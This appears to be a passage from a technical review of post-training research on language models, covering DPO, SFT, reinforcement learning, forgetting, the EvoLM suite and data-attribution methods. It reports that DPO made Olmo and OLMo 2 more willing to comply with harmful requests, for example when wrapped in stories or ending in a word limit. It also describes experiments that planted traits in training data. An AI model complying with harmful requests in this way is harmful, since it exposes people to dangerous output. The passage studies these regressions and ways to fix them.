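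The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often after DPO. Refusals are the answers that best express many safety-related values, so a general drop in refusals lowers all of those values together. Their method probably detects little beyond that drop, which makes the correlation less impressive than it sounds.

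The forum post, which calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive", also reports failures. One preference dataset contained pairs of answers to harmful prompts, with the safer answer marked as preferred. DPO on this dataset still made Olmo less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than Olmo's own. The subtraction in step 1 gave the wrong direction because it leaves out the model's own answer.

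In another test, the researchers ran DPO on a sample of Olmo's preference data, then again with every label swapped. Swapping reverses every $v_d$, so the method predicts equal and opposite changes, but the run with swapped labels, which favoured refusals, changed the values more. Both runs used the same text, so the difference most likely came from the starting model. SFT had already trained it to refuse, and strengthening that tendency was probably easier than undoing it.

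### Changing the data and running DPO again

Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows the effect of the whole DPO stage, but not which of the several hundred thousand preference pairs caused it, or whether the learning rate did.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, altered one component of Olmo's pipeline and compared the result with the official checkpoint. DPO had improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when they came as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this to preference pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't, then tested changes to the data. It also found a change that researchers would be unlikely to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

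The search method comes from Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. Statistical tests then identify features that are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Once a developer has found an unwanted concept $u$, one remedy is to subtract it from the reward:

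$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Other remedies remove the data responsible, or supply the concept through the prompt or the activations during training so that the weights do not have to learn it. To test these remedies on traits with a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5 per cent of the SFT and DPO prompts for a Llama 8B model. The remedies greatly reduced the traits, though deleting individual tokens was unreliable for traits spread through a whole answer.

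In *predictive data debugging*, Goodfire claims that correcting preference data improves both safety and general performance. Ai2's account gives no figures for Olmo, but an earlier experiment on OLMo 2 7B does. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that after DPO the model sometimes complied with a harmful request when the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, while the SFT model almost never did.

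They ran the DPO and SFT models' answers to 150 prompts of this kind through the SFT model and computed the average difference in activations between the two sets. They then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by how closely each pair's own activation difference matched the direction of that average, changed the top 30,000, and ran DPO again from the same SFT checkpoint.

| DPO data | Harmful answers |
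|---|---|
| Original | Nearly 8% |
| Top 30,000 pairs removed | 2.9% |
| Labels of those pairs swapped | 1.7% |

Choosing pairs with a gradient-based method or a language model judge reduced the behaviour less, so shrinking the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

The retrained models share their pretraining, their SFT and over 90% of their DPO data with the original, so the only remaining explanations for the difference are the edited pairs and chance. Two successive checkpoints, by contrast, differ by an entire training stage. An official checkpoint is an imperfect control because the developer may have picked it from several runs. Retraining on the unedited data with several seeds would give a fairer baseline. The result also covers only one SFT checkpoint, and the swapped-label test suggests that another might respond differently.

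### Forgetting in released models

Average scores can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before fine-tuning and 700 afterwards. It may have lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or lost 150 and gained 50. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compare answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They define forgetting, $F$, as the share of questions that a model gets right before a stage and wrong after it, and call the reverse change backward transfer. In the second case, forgetting is 15 per cent and backward transfer is 5 per cent.

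Some of these changes are luck. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones. With accuracy $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ before the stage and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ after it, the forgetting to expect from guessing alone is

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}})$$

In the example this is $(0.2/3)\times0.3=0.02$, which leaves 13 per cent as real forgetting. The same correction reduces the gains to 3 per cent. The formula assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A fine-tuned model may well repeat its old guesses, and the correction then subtracts too much and understates forgetting.

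Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 pairs of released models on 12 benchmarks. They describe forgetting of 10 to 20 per cent as moderate.

| Training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, highest for culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high in maths and logic |
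| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | Low | Low, except in maths with written answers |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

This is far less forgetting than research on continual learning suggests. In Harmon and colleagues' summary of ten earlier studies, seven found high forgetting, often after fine-tuning on several tasks in sequence. Released pipelines tend to mix many kinds of data, which may limit forgetting. Among chat models with heavy reasoning training, the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix of data, showed low to moderate forgetting, while OpenCodeReasoner, trained on a narrower mix, showed high forgetting.

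The measure counts some failures to answer in the expected form as forgetting. One group of coding models put their answers inside Python code, and OpenCodeReasoner gave numbers when the test required letters. The gains have a similar problem because the prompts differed between models. Base models received worked examples, while instruction-tuned models were asked directly to reason.

Harmon and colleagues didn't separate SFT from reinforcement learning because the two looked alike in their data. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in an experiment that held the task and starting model fixed. The similar averages across released models are weak evidence against that finding, because those models also differ in size, data and amount of training.

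### Regressions across published models

With enough published models, one can try to adjust for such differences statistically. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) takes this approach with open pretrained models, asking how much design choices, such as the make-up of the training data, improve predictions based on model size and token count. In its simplest form, a regression of this kind is

$$S_i=b_0+b_1\log N_i+b_2\log D_i+b_3x_i+e_i$$

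Here $S_i$ is model $i$'s benchmark score, $N_i$ its number of weights, $D_i$ its number of training tokens, $x_i$ a design choice and $e_i$ the error. If $x_i$ is 1 for models with a lot of code in their corpus and 0 for the rest, $b_3$ estimates how much better the code-heavy models score at the same size and token count. A developer usually wants to know instead how much a model would improve if its corpus had more code and nothing else changed.

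The answers differ because developers tend to make certain choices together. Suppose training on more code raises a model's score by 1 point and better filtering of web text raises it by 6. If 80 per cent of code-heavy models use the better filter, compared with 20 per cent of the others, a regression that leaves out filtering will estimate the effect of code as $1+6\times(0.8-0.2)=4.6$ points. Including the filter would correct the estimate, but few developers publish such details. If every code-heavy model used the better filter and no other model did, the regression could not separate the two effects, however many models it included.

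Newer models seemed to achieve higher exam scores for the same compute, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared once they accounted for training on the test task. Models from one family also share data and code, so six sizes of Qwen provide much less evidence than six independent projects.

Post-training adds a further difficulty because developers choose later stages in response to earlier results. If they give weak base models more SFT, a regression across models can make SFT look harmful even when it helps every model. The regression may still predict the next model's performance well if its developer follows the same habits. Learning what happens when one habit changes requires training models that break the pattern, for example by adding code to the training data without also improving the data filter.

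## EvoLM: a suite of over 100 models that covers every stage

Researchers can study the effect of one training choice by training models themselves and changing only that choice. For *EvoLM* (2025), Qi, Nie and colleagues trained more than 100 language models from scratch. Fewer than half went through every stage up to reinforcement learning, and the others stopped after pretraining, mid-training or SFT. The main models have 1 or 4 billion weights. The team released them with the training data and code for every stage.

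### The design

Qi and colleagues pretrained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of about 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web text. They used 20 to 320 billion tokens for the 1B models and 80 to 320 billion for the 4B models. For mid-training, which they call continued pretraining, they used up to 50 billion tokens of FineMath, a collection of mathematical text. Most of the mid-training mixes also included some FineWeb-Edu to preserve the model's general knowledge, a technique known as replay.

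The SFT examples were maths problems from three public datasets, with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning used PPO on problems of the same kind, with a reward for a correct final answer. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, a hundredth of the one in the OLMo 2 repeat described earlier, so the penalty probably did little to keep the policy close to the SFT model.

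Each pretraining length has its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule. For the 1B-parameter model, the rate rises to $2\times10^{-4}$ over the first tenth of training, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The model trained on 40 billion tokens has therefore completed its schedule, unlike an intermediate checkpoint from a longer run, which Qi and colleagues found to be a poor substitute. Mid-training and SFT also use complete schedules, while in reinforcement learning the rate stays constant after a short warm-up.

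The name of each model records its training. For 1B-160BT-8+42BT-100Kep1-100Kep16, it reads as follows.

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1B | 1 billion weights |
| 160BT | Pretraining on 160 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu |
| 8+42BT | Mid-training on 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and 42 billion of FineMath |
| 100Kep1 | SFT on 100,000 examples for one epoch |
| 100Kep16 | Reinforcement learning on 100,000 problems for 16 epochs |

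Most of the experiments vary one stage of this pipeline, usually with eight epochs of reinforcement learning instead of 16. The released models listed on the *EvoLM* project page are far from a full set of combinations. For example, no model pretrained on 320 billion tokens has had more than one epoch of SFT, so the suite can't show whether longer pretraining changes how much SFT is best.

Qi and colleagues tested the finished models on two sets of maths problems they call in-domain, GSM8K-Platinum (a cleaned-up set of school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They class four other tests as out-of-domain: predicting the output of short Python functions, logic puzzles with conflicting rules, commonsense questions that take several steps, and word problems about tables. The table problems are still mathematics, so some out-of-domain tasks are much closer to the training data than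 others.

For each problem, the model gives one greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. The sampled answers are used to calculate the share that are correct, the accuracy of a majority vote, and pass@16.

### Pretraining gains flatten

Base models took a different set of tests, six benchmarks that require no conversational ability. Their average scores were:

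| Pretraining tokens | 1B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 46.4% | not trained |
| 40 billion | 49.4% | not trained |
| 80 billion | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| 160 billion | 52.3% | 55.3% |
| 320 billion | 52.5% | 56.9% |

Increasing the 1B model's training data from 20 to 80 billion tokens added 5.4 points, while increasing it from 80 to 320 billion added only 0.6. Qi and colleagues estimate that gains flatten at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter (model weight). The 4B models provide little evidence for the upper end of this range, because 320 billion tokens is only 80 per parameter at that size.

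The average also hides some progress. Between 80 and 320 billion tokens, the 1B model gained 2.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but lost 0.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. In the same comparison, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 55.3 per cent after 9 trillion tokens. Its data and training recipe differ from EvoLM's, but its score suggests that the EvoLM plateau is not a hard limit for models of this size.

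Longer pretraining didn't reliably improve post-trained models either, and Qi and colleagues found that it lowered scores on some tasks. Other researchers have reported a stronger version of this effect, which they call catastrophic overtraining.

### Size and tokens interact

After the same 50-billion-token mid-training and the same SFT, Qi and colleagues compared the greedy in-domain accuracy of the two model sizes. With 80 billion pretraining tokens, the 4B model scored 0.8 points lower than the 1B model. With 160 billion, it scored 9.2 points higher. The interaction is

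$$I=9.2-(-0.8)=10.0$$

so doubling the number of pretraining tokens helped the larger model by 10.0 points more than it helped the smaller one. A team that compared the sizes only at 80 billion tokens would have found no reason to pay for the larger model.

Model size and the number of pretraining tokens are both chosen at the first stage, so this is not an interaction between stages, although the test was taken after SFT. A similar reversal was present before mid-training. On the base-model tests, the larger model trailed by 1.7 points at 80 billion tokens and led by 3.0 at 160 billion, an interaction of 4.7 points. It is hard to judge whether the later stages amplified the difference, because a point on a maths test isn't equivalent to a point on HellaSwag.

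A likely reason is that 80 billion tokens is plenty for the 1B model, at 80 tokens per parameter, but not for the 4B model, at 20. The Chinchilla rule for using a fixed amount of compute efficiently uses this ratio of 20, but a model trained at that ratio can still improve a lot with more data. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so training a 4B model on 80 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training a 1B model on 320 billion. With that much compute, the 1B model did better on the base tests, scoring 52.5 per cent against the 4B model's 50.2.

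The 4B and 1B models differed in more than size, though. The 4B models used a lower peak learning rate and batches twice as large, so they had about 38,000 updates over 80 billion tokens, compared with 76,000 for the 1B model. Different sizes often need different settings, but the 4B model's poor start could partly be due to having half as many updates.

Some differences between the models may also be due to chance. The appendix gives standard errors, most of them below half a percentage point, from four experiments with different random seeds. It gives them only for measures that depend on random samples, such as pass@16, and not for greedy accuracy. Retraining a model would change its greedy answers, but repeating the test would not, so the four seeds almost certainly controlled the sampling of answers. The released list also has just one model for each configuration. The standard errors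 therefore leave out the variation between training runs.

The size of that variation is unknown here. If the runs are independent, the interaction has twice the standard deviation of a single score, so 10.0 points would exceed two standard deviations only if a single score's standard deviation were below 2.5 points. That is plausible for SFT on this much data, and the base models show a matching pattern, which makes a fluke less likely. The size of the interaction is much less certain than its direction.

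### Mid-training on mathematics

Of the effects for which Qi and colleagues report a simple before-and-after figure, the largest came from mid-training. A 1B model pretrained on 160 billion tokens and then fine-tuned solved 6.04 per cent of the GSM8K-Platinum problems without mid-training and 21.01 per cent with the best mid-training mix.

The second model also trained on 50 billion more tokens. A stricter control would have trained the first model on another 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The extra training would probably have helped little, since even 160 billion extra tokens of general text raised the 1B model's base score by only 0.2 points, although those base tests contain little mathematics.

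Qi and colleagues kept mid-training at 50 billion tokens and tried replaying 0, 1.6, 8 and 16 billion tokens of pretraining data within it. Eight billion worked best. They describe this as 5 per cent replay because it is 5 per cent of the 160 billion tokens used in pretraining, but it makes up 16 per cent of the mid-training mix. Someone who copied the recipe with replay at 5 per cent of the mix would use only 2.5 billion tokens, which is closer to the 1.6 billion that did less well.

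A share of 16 per cent is close to the 20 per cent replay that *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses when preparing models to act with tools. The paper settled on that figure after finding no clear benefit from 40 per cent. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training, its N-3.5 Super model scored within 1.2 points of the starting checkpoint in knowledge, maths, code and commonsense.

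That recipe also shows why the best share may not transfer from one pipeline to another. Its developers found that a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ was too low to get the full benefit of mid-training, but too high a rate damaged general abilities even with replay. In EvoLM, mid-training uses the same schedule as pretraining, so a 1B model that finished pretraining at $2\times10^{-5}$ goes back up to ten times that rate. Some of the forgetting that replay prevented may have come from this jump. EvoLM varied the mix but kept the schedule fixed, so its results don't show how much replay a gentler schedule would need.

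In another experiment, Qi and colleagues fixed replay at 8 billion tokens and raised the amount of FineMath from 2 to 42 billion. In-domain accuracy after SFT rose steadily as FineMath increased, and reinforcement learning then added more to the models that had trained on more maths. With too little maths, reinforcement learning could even lower the score, so its effect depended on the earlier training. The models trained on the most maths also improved on the out-of-domain tests after post-training on mathematics alone.

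Part of the explanation may be that a weaker model gives PPO fewer correct answers to learn from. If PPO samples one answer to each of 1,024 problems, a model that solves 6 per cent of them produces about 61 correct answers, while one that solves 21 per cent produces about 215. This would explain smaller gains, but not declines in performance.

In this experiment, raising FineMath from 2 to 42 billion tokens also lengthens the stage from 10 to 50 billion and cuts the share of replay from 80 to 16 per cent. The results come from 1B models, and the project page still lists the 4B models with smaller amounts of FineMath as "coming soon".

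### Too much SFT

For SFT, the team trained the best mid-trained model on 100,000 examples for between one and 32 epochs. In-domain accuracy kept rising with more epochs, though the gains shrank, while out-of-domain accuracy peaked at two to four epochs and then declined. Using more examples for a single epoch also gave shrinking in-domain gains and didn't reliably improve out-of-domain accuracy.

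Each of these models then went through the same eight epochs of reinforcement learning on 100,000 problems. The more SFT a model had received, the less it gained, especially when the extra SFT came from repeating the same examples. This is partly expected, because a model that already solves more problems has less room to improve. A smaller gain would matter to a developer only if the model also ended up worse than one with less SFT.

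*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that outcome in experiments that include Llama3-8B-Instruct followed by GRPO on MATH problems. SFT scores often kept improving even with excessive training, but the model with the best SFT score was typically not the best after reinforcement learning. The agreement is useful because the model family, size and algorithm all differ from EvoLM's. However, for the same amount of SFT compute, a few passes over a smaller dataset gave higher scores than one pass over a larger one, both before and after reinforcement learning.

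It's hard to tell from the loss when to stop SFT. Across the post-trained EvoLM models, loss on held-out text had almost no correlation with accuracy on the reasoning tests. Scores from a separate 8B reward model tracked accuracy more closely. On most tests, their correlation with the accuracy of a majority vote was between about 0.62 and 0.84, and it was weakest on commonsense questions. All the models in this comparison share one mid-trained base, so the result doesn't show that the reward model could pick the better of two base models.

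### What more reinforcement learning changes

Qi and colleagues next varied the amount of reinforcement learning, training for up to 32 epochs on 100,000 problems or for eight epochs on up to 400,000 problems. Greedy and majority-vote accuracy rose until about 150,000 to 200,000 problems, both in-domain and out-of-domain, and then levelled off. In their summary, they put saturation earlier, at 50,000 to 100,000 problems or four to eight epochs, so these thresholds are approximate.

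Pass@16 stopped rising much sooner and then fell, while the share of correct samples continued to increase. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen.

| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average share correct | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before more training | 50% | 10% | 30% | 91% |
| After more training | 90% | 2% | 46% | 64% |

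The model becomes much more reliable on the problem it could already solve half the time, but its chance of solving the other problem at least once in 16 attempts drops from 81 to 28 per cent. The change therefore helps a user who asks only once but hurts one who can check 16 answers.

Majority voting shows the benefit of this shift. After SFT alone, the majority answer was sometimes less accurate than the greedy one, because poor solutions outnumbered good ones. After reinforcement learning, the majority answer was always more accurate in the models that Qi and colleagues compared.

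EvoLM concludes that, past the saturation point, reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more frequent and doesn't necessarily improve the underlying reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), another controlled study, found gains beyond that. When pretraining had included some difficult material, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on hard problems by more than 22 points.

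The fall in pass@16 is more informative in-domain than on some of the other tests. The answer to each logic puzzle is true, false or uncertain, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a pass@16 of 99.8 per cent. If training makes a model give the same answer every time, its pass@16 can drop a long way without any loss of ability. Guessing like this doesn't work on MATH, where the model must produce the answer itself.

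Performance dropped sharply for the models trained on 350,000 and 400,000 problems. In the last steps of training, both models began to write much longer answers, which often ran past the length limit. At least some of the drop therefore came from unfinished answers, and the models may still have been able to solve the problems. The 400,000-problem model's results were also erratic, with a standard error of 9.6 points on out-of-domain pass@16 even though the appendix averages four sets of samples.

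The total amount of training can't be the whole cause. If the model writes one answer per problem in each epoch, eight epochs on 400,000 problems and 32 epochs on 100,000 both produce 3.2 million training answers, yet the 32-epoch run remained stable. The greater variety of problems in the larger dataset may also matter. But each setup was run only once, and long reinforcement learning runs can fail by chance. The result is a good reason to monitor answer length, but it is too little evidence to set a limit on the number of problems.

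### Low scores and lucky answers

In the mid-training comparison, EvoLM's best score on school word problems after SFT was about 21 per cent. Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 94.4 per cent on MATH, a harder benchmark, after SFT. A model as weak as EvoLM's can still learn a lot by imitating a stronger model's solutions, so the balance between the stages may be quite different for a model that already solves most of the problems.

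The reward also depends only on the final answer, so it can miss faulty reasoning, as three published examples from the reference 1B model show. In one, a customer pays for a 70-dollar hat with four 20-dollar notes. The model subtracts 80 from 70, gets −10 and reports 10 dollars in change, which is correct. In another, a logic puzzle, it treats six friends as no fewer than nine and then answers a different question from the one asked, but its final answer, "True", is correct. Three examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but they do show that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

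### Dividing a fixed number of examples

To test how best to split 100,000 maths problems between SFT and reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues tried five divisions, from 10,000 for SFT and 90,000 for reinforcement learning to the reverse, with four epochs of each. In-domain accuracy rose with more SFT examples, up to about 70,000, but out-of-domain accuracy was highest with only 10,000. Both the 1B and the 4B models followed this pattern.

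The experiment didn't test SFT or reinforcement learning alone. The best split for out-of-domain performance was at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum could lie beyond it. The split also changes how many updates each method gets. At the batch sizes listed for the 1B model, reinforcement learning gets about 350 updates from 90,000 problems and 39 from 10,000, while SFT gets between about 310 and 2,800. A model with 39 updates has barely begun reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra problems from the effect of extra training on them.

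*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly divided 20,000 examples for predicting what proteins do. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share for SFT | Share for RL | In-domain F1 | Out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.917 | 0.936 |
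| 50% | 50% | 0.929 | 0.957 |

Here the same division was best on both tests, so there was no trade-off. This may be because both tests concern protein function, while EvoLM's out-of-domain tests require different skills, such as tracing code. An even split scored higher than 40 per cent SFT, so scores don't fall smoothly as SFT increases, and the small gap between 20 and 25 per cent may be noise. The large gap between no SFT and a little SFT is much more convincing.

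A small amount of SFT also helped in experiments with preference data, which EvoLM doesn't include. EvoLM's PPO stage rewards correct answers, and its 8B reward model only evaluates finished models. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on several model families, splitting totals of 100 to 20,000 examples per task between SFT and preference training. Starting preference training directly from a base model worked poorly compared with using even less than 10 per cent of the data for SFT first. Beyond that, the results support putting most of the budget into preference data. They don't show whether mid-training changes the best split, as EvoLM's results suggest it might, because testing that would require varying the base model's training too.

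## What reinforcement learning adds when the pretraining data are known

In EvoLM, pass@16 fell as reinforcement learning continued, although a single answer became more likely to be right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in public models with up to 32 billion weights. They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but doesn't enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If so, a model's reasoning ability comes mostly from the earlier stages.

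### The case that reinforcement learning only selects

Yue and colleagues compared released models trained with reinforcement learning against their base models, which were mostly Qwen2.5 models, plus one Llama. On six maths benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the six, a 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same trend. In a separate run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt (pass@1) but declined with 256 attempts (pass@256).

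With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

They also asked whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model, using perplexity:

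$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own most typical answers. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. It could also miss a rare but decisive step, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens in an answer. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent.

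A Qwen model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek R1 was a better control. It beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the base models hadn't reached the limit of what pass@k could measure.

The comparison still doesn't establish the cause, because Qwen's pretraining corpus is not public. Wu and colleagues found strong signs that it contained MATH-500 problems, and the random-reward experiments showed how much of a gain can come from behaviours Qwen already had. If a corpus covers a benchmark thoroughly, the base model will solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, and reinforcement learning can add little. The same training might add more on problems that the corpus doesn't cover. Researchers need to know what is in the pretraining corpus to tell these cases apart.

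### Echo Chamber: one answer format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mixtures of public maths data. Most mixtures combined mathematical documents and code with one or more of three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format.

| Dataset | Size | Format of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million problems | A Python function with a fixed name |
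| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million problems | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million problems | Ordinary prose |

They then ran PPO on the base model, without SFT first, using GSM8K's training questions. They could see which part of the corpus each answer resembled by searching the model's answers for these formats.

A 150M-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the questions, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose by about 5 per cent, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

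A simple calculation shows why one format might take over. Suppose a model uses format A with probability $p$, and its answers are correct with probability $a$ in that format and $b$ in the other. Its expected reward is $J=pa+(1-p)b$. If $s$ is the log-odds of choosing A, the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{ds}=p(1-p)(a-b)$$

Reinforcement learning shifts a model's answers towards whichever format is more accurate, even if that format starts out rarer. One model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began with 28 per cent of its answers in TinyGSM's format and 62 per cent in OpenMathInstruct1's, but ended up using TinyGSM's.

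The calculation holds $a$ and $b$ fixed, but both change during training. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, the base model started with similar shares and was still more accurate in TinyGSM's format. Although nothing in the base model's answers obviously pointed to a switch, PPO moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's format, and its accuracy fell. GRPO produced the same switch from that base model, so the cause is probably not specific to PPO.

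The dominant format also changed with model size. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 1B model on the same three datasets, it converged on prose during reinforcement learning, although prose had initially been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. They suggest that the larger model has more capacity to solve problems in prose, while the smaller one depends on simple code. A developer who used the 150M model as a small-scale trial would have predicted the wrong format for the 1B model.

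Reinforcement learning also changed answers within a format. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM still improved, and its answers followed the dataset's conventions more closely, including the type of quotation mark. Repeating TinyGSM up to eight times in pretraining raised the final score and the gain from PPO, but PPO did not raise pass@64 in any of these models.

The evidence on whether a KL penalty preserves diversity is mixed. With a penalty ten times as strong, the 150M model kept some prose answers, pass@64 held steady and pass@1 was about the same. GRPO with the stronger penalty still converged on one format. When Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty to their GRPO runs, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower.

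The 1B models also improved on MATH-500, although PPO had used only easier school problems.

| Worked problems in pretraining | Before PPO | After PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 points |
| TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 points |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 points |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 points |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the score before PPO by 28.6 points, far more than PPO added to any model. OpenMathInstruct2 includes synthetic problems derived from MATH's training questions, so models trained on it had already seen problems somewhat like those in the test. PPO's gain was 5.4 points larger with OpenMathInstruct2 than without it, but PPO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 with it and 2.1 without it. Pretraining clearly sets the level of performance, but which mixture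 benefits more from PPO depends on whether the gain is measured in points or odds.

### Problems with a known number of steps

Echo Chamber's datasets are known, but the difficulty of their problems isn't measured. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University used a generator that controls difficulty. The generator first draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then fills in the numbers and writes the problem as a story about, say, a zoo or a school. For example, the north zoo might have 3 lions, and the south zoo twice as many lions plus 4 elephants. Finding the number of animals in the south zoo then takes two operations. The same graph can also become a school problem with identical arithmetic.

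The number of operations sets a problem's difficulty. The team pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations, then applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems. A program rebuilt the graph from each answer and marked the answer correct only if every required step and the final result were right. This excludes answers that reach the right result through wrong or missing steps, such as the ones in EvoLM's published examples.

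| Operations | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Close to 100% | None, whatever the training problems |
| 11–14 | Above zero | Rises when training uses problems of 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Close to zero | Rises when training uses problems of 11–14 operations |

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On longer problems, training on those with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, even on problems longer than any the model had trained on. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought little improvement because the base model almost never solved one.

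Reinforcement learning helped most when it used training problems that the base model usually failed but sometimes solved. The gains were smaller for models whose pretraining had already included many of the harder problems.

In another experiment, the team varied how much the model saw of one setting during pretraining. The pretraining data contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with only two. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all difficulties. When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skill to them. With 1 per cent, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations.

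That 1 per cent isn't a general threshold, because what the examples contain matters as well as how many there are. In a separate test where the school problems covered all difficulties, a 0.1 per cent share was enough for substantial transfer, even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. Even 1 per cent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens.

### Mid-training and reinforcement learning at equal compute

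The Carnegie Mellon team also divided a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on the same mix of mostly 11-to-14-operation problems. To compare costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. For a model with $P$ weights, next-token training costs about $6P$ calculations per token. GRPO costs about $2P$ to generate a token, $2P$ to score it with the reference model and $6P$ to update the weights. The total of $10P$ is five-thirds as much, so

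$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r=6$ the number of answers to each and $L=2{,}048$ the tokens per answer, including the prompt.

On problems of 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. The best split between the two stages depended on the goal. Allocating 20 per cent to reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while allocating 80 per cent worked best on the hardest problems.

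The advantage of mid-training did not hold at every budget. From 8.4 billion tokens upwards, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the 80 per cent split still had the highest pass@1. These budgets are very large for a model pretrained on 10 billion tokens.

The conversion is also approximate. It assumes every answer has the maximum length, so it overstates the compute used by reinforcement learning if most answers are shorter. By the same formula, the main experiment's 100 steps of reinforcement learning equal 2.1 billion tokens, yet the paper describes the run with only mid-training as using 1 billion. The 10.8 points are good evidence that some mid-training before reinforcement learning helps at modest compute budgets, but they don't establish precisely how much of one stage is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

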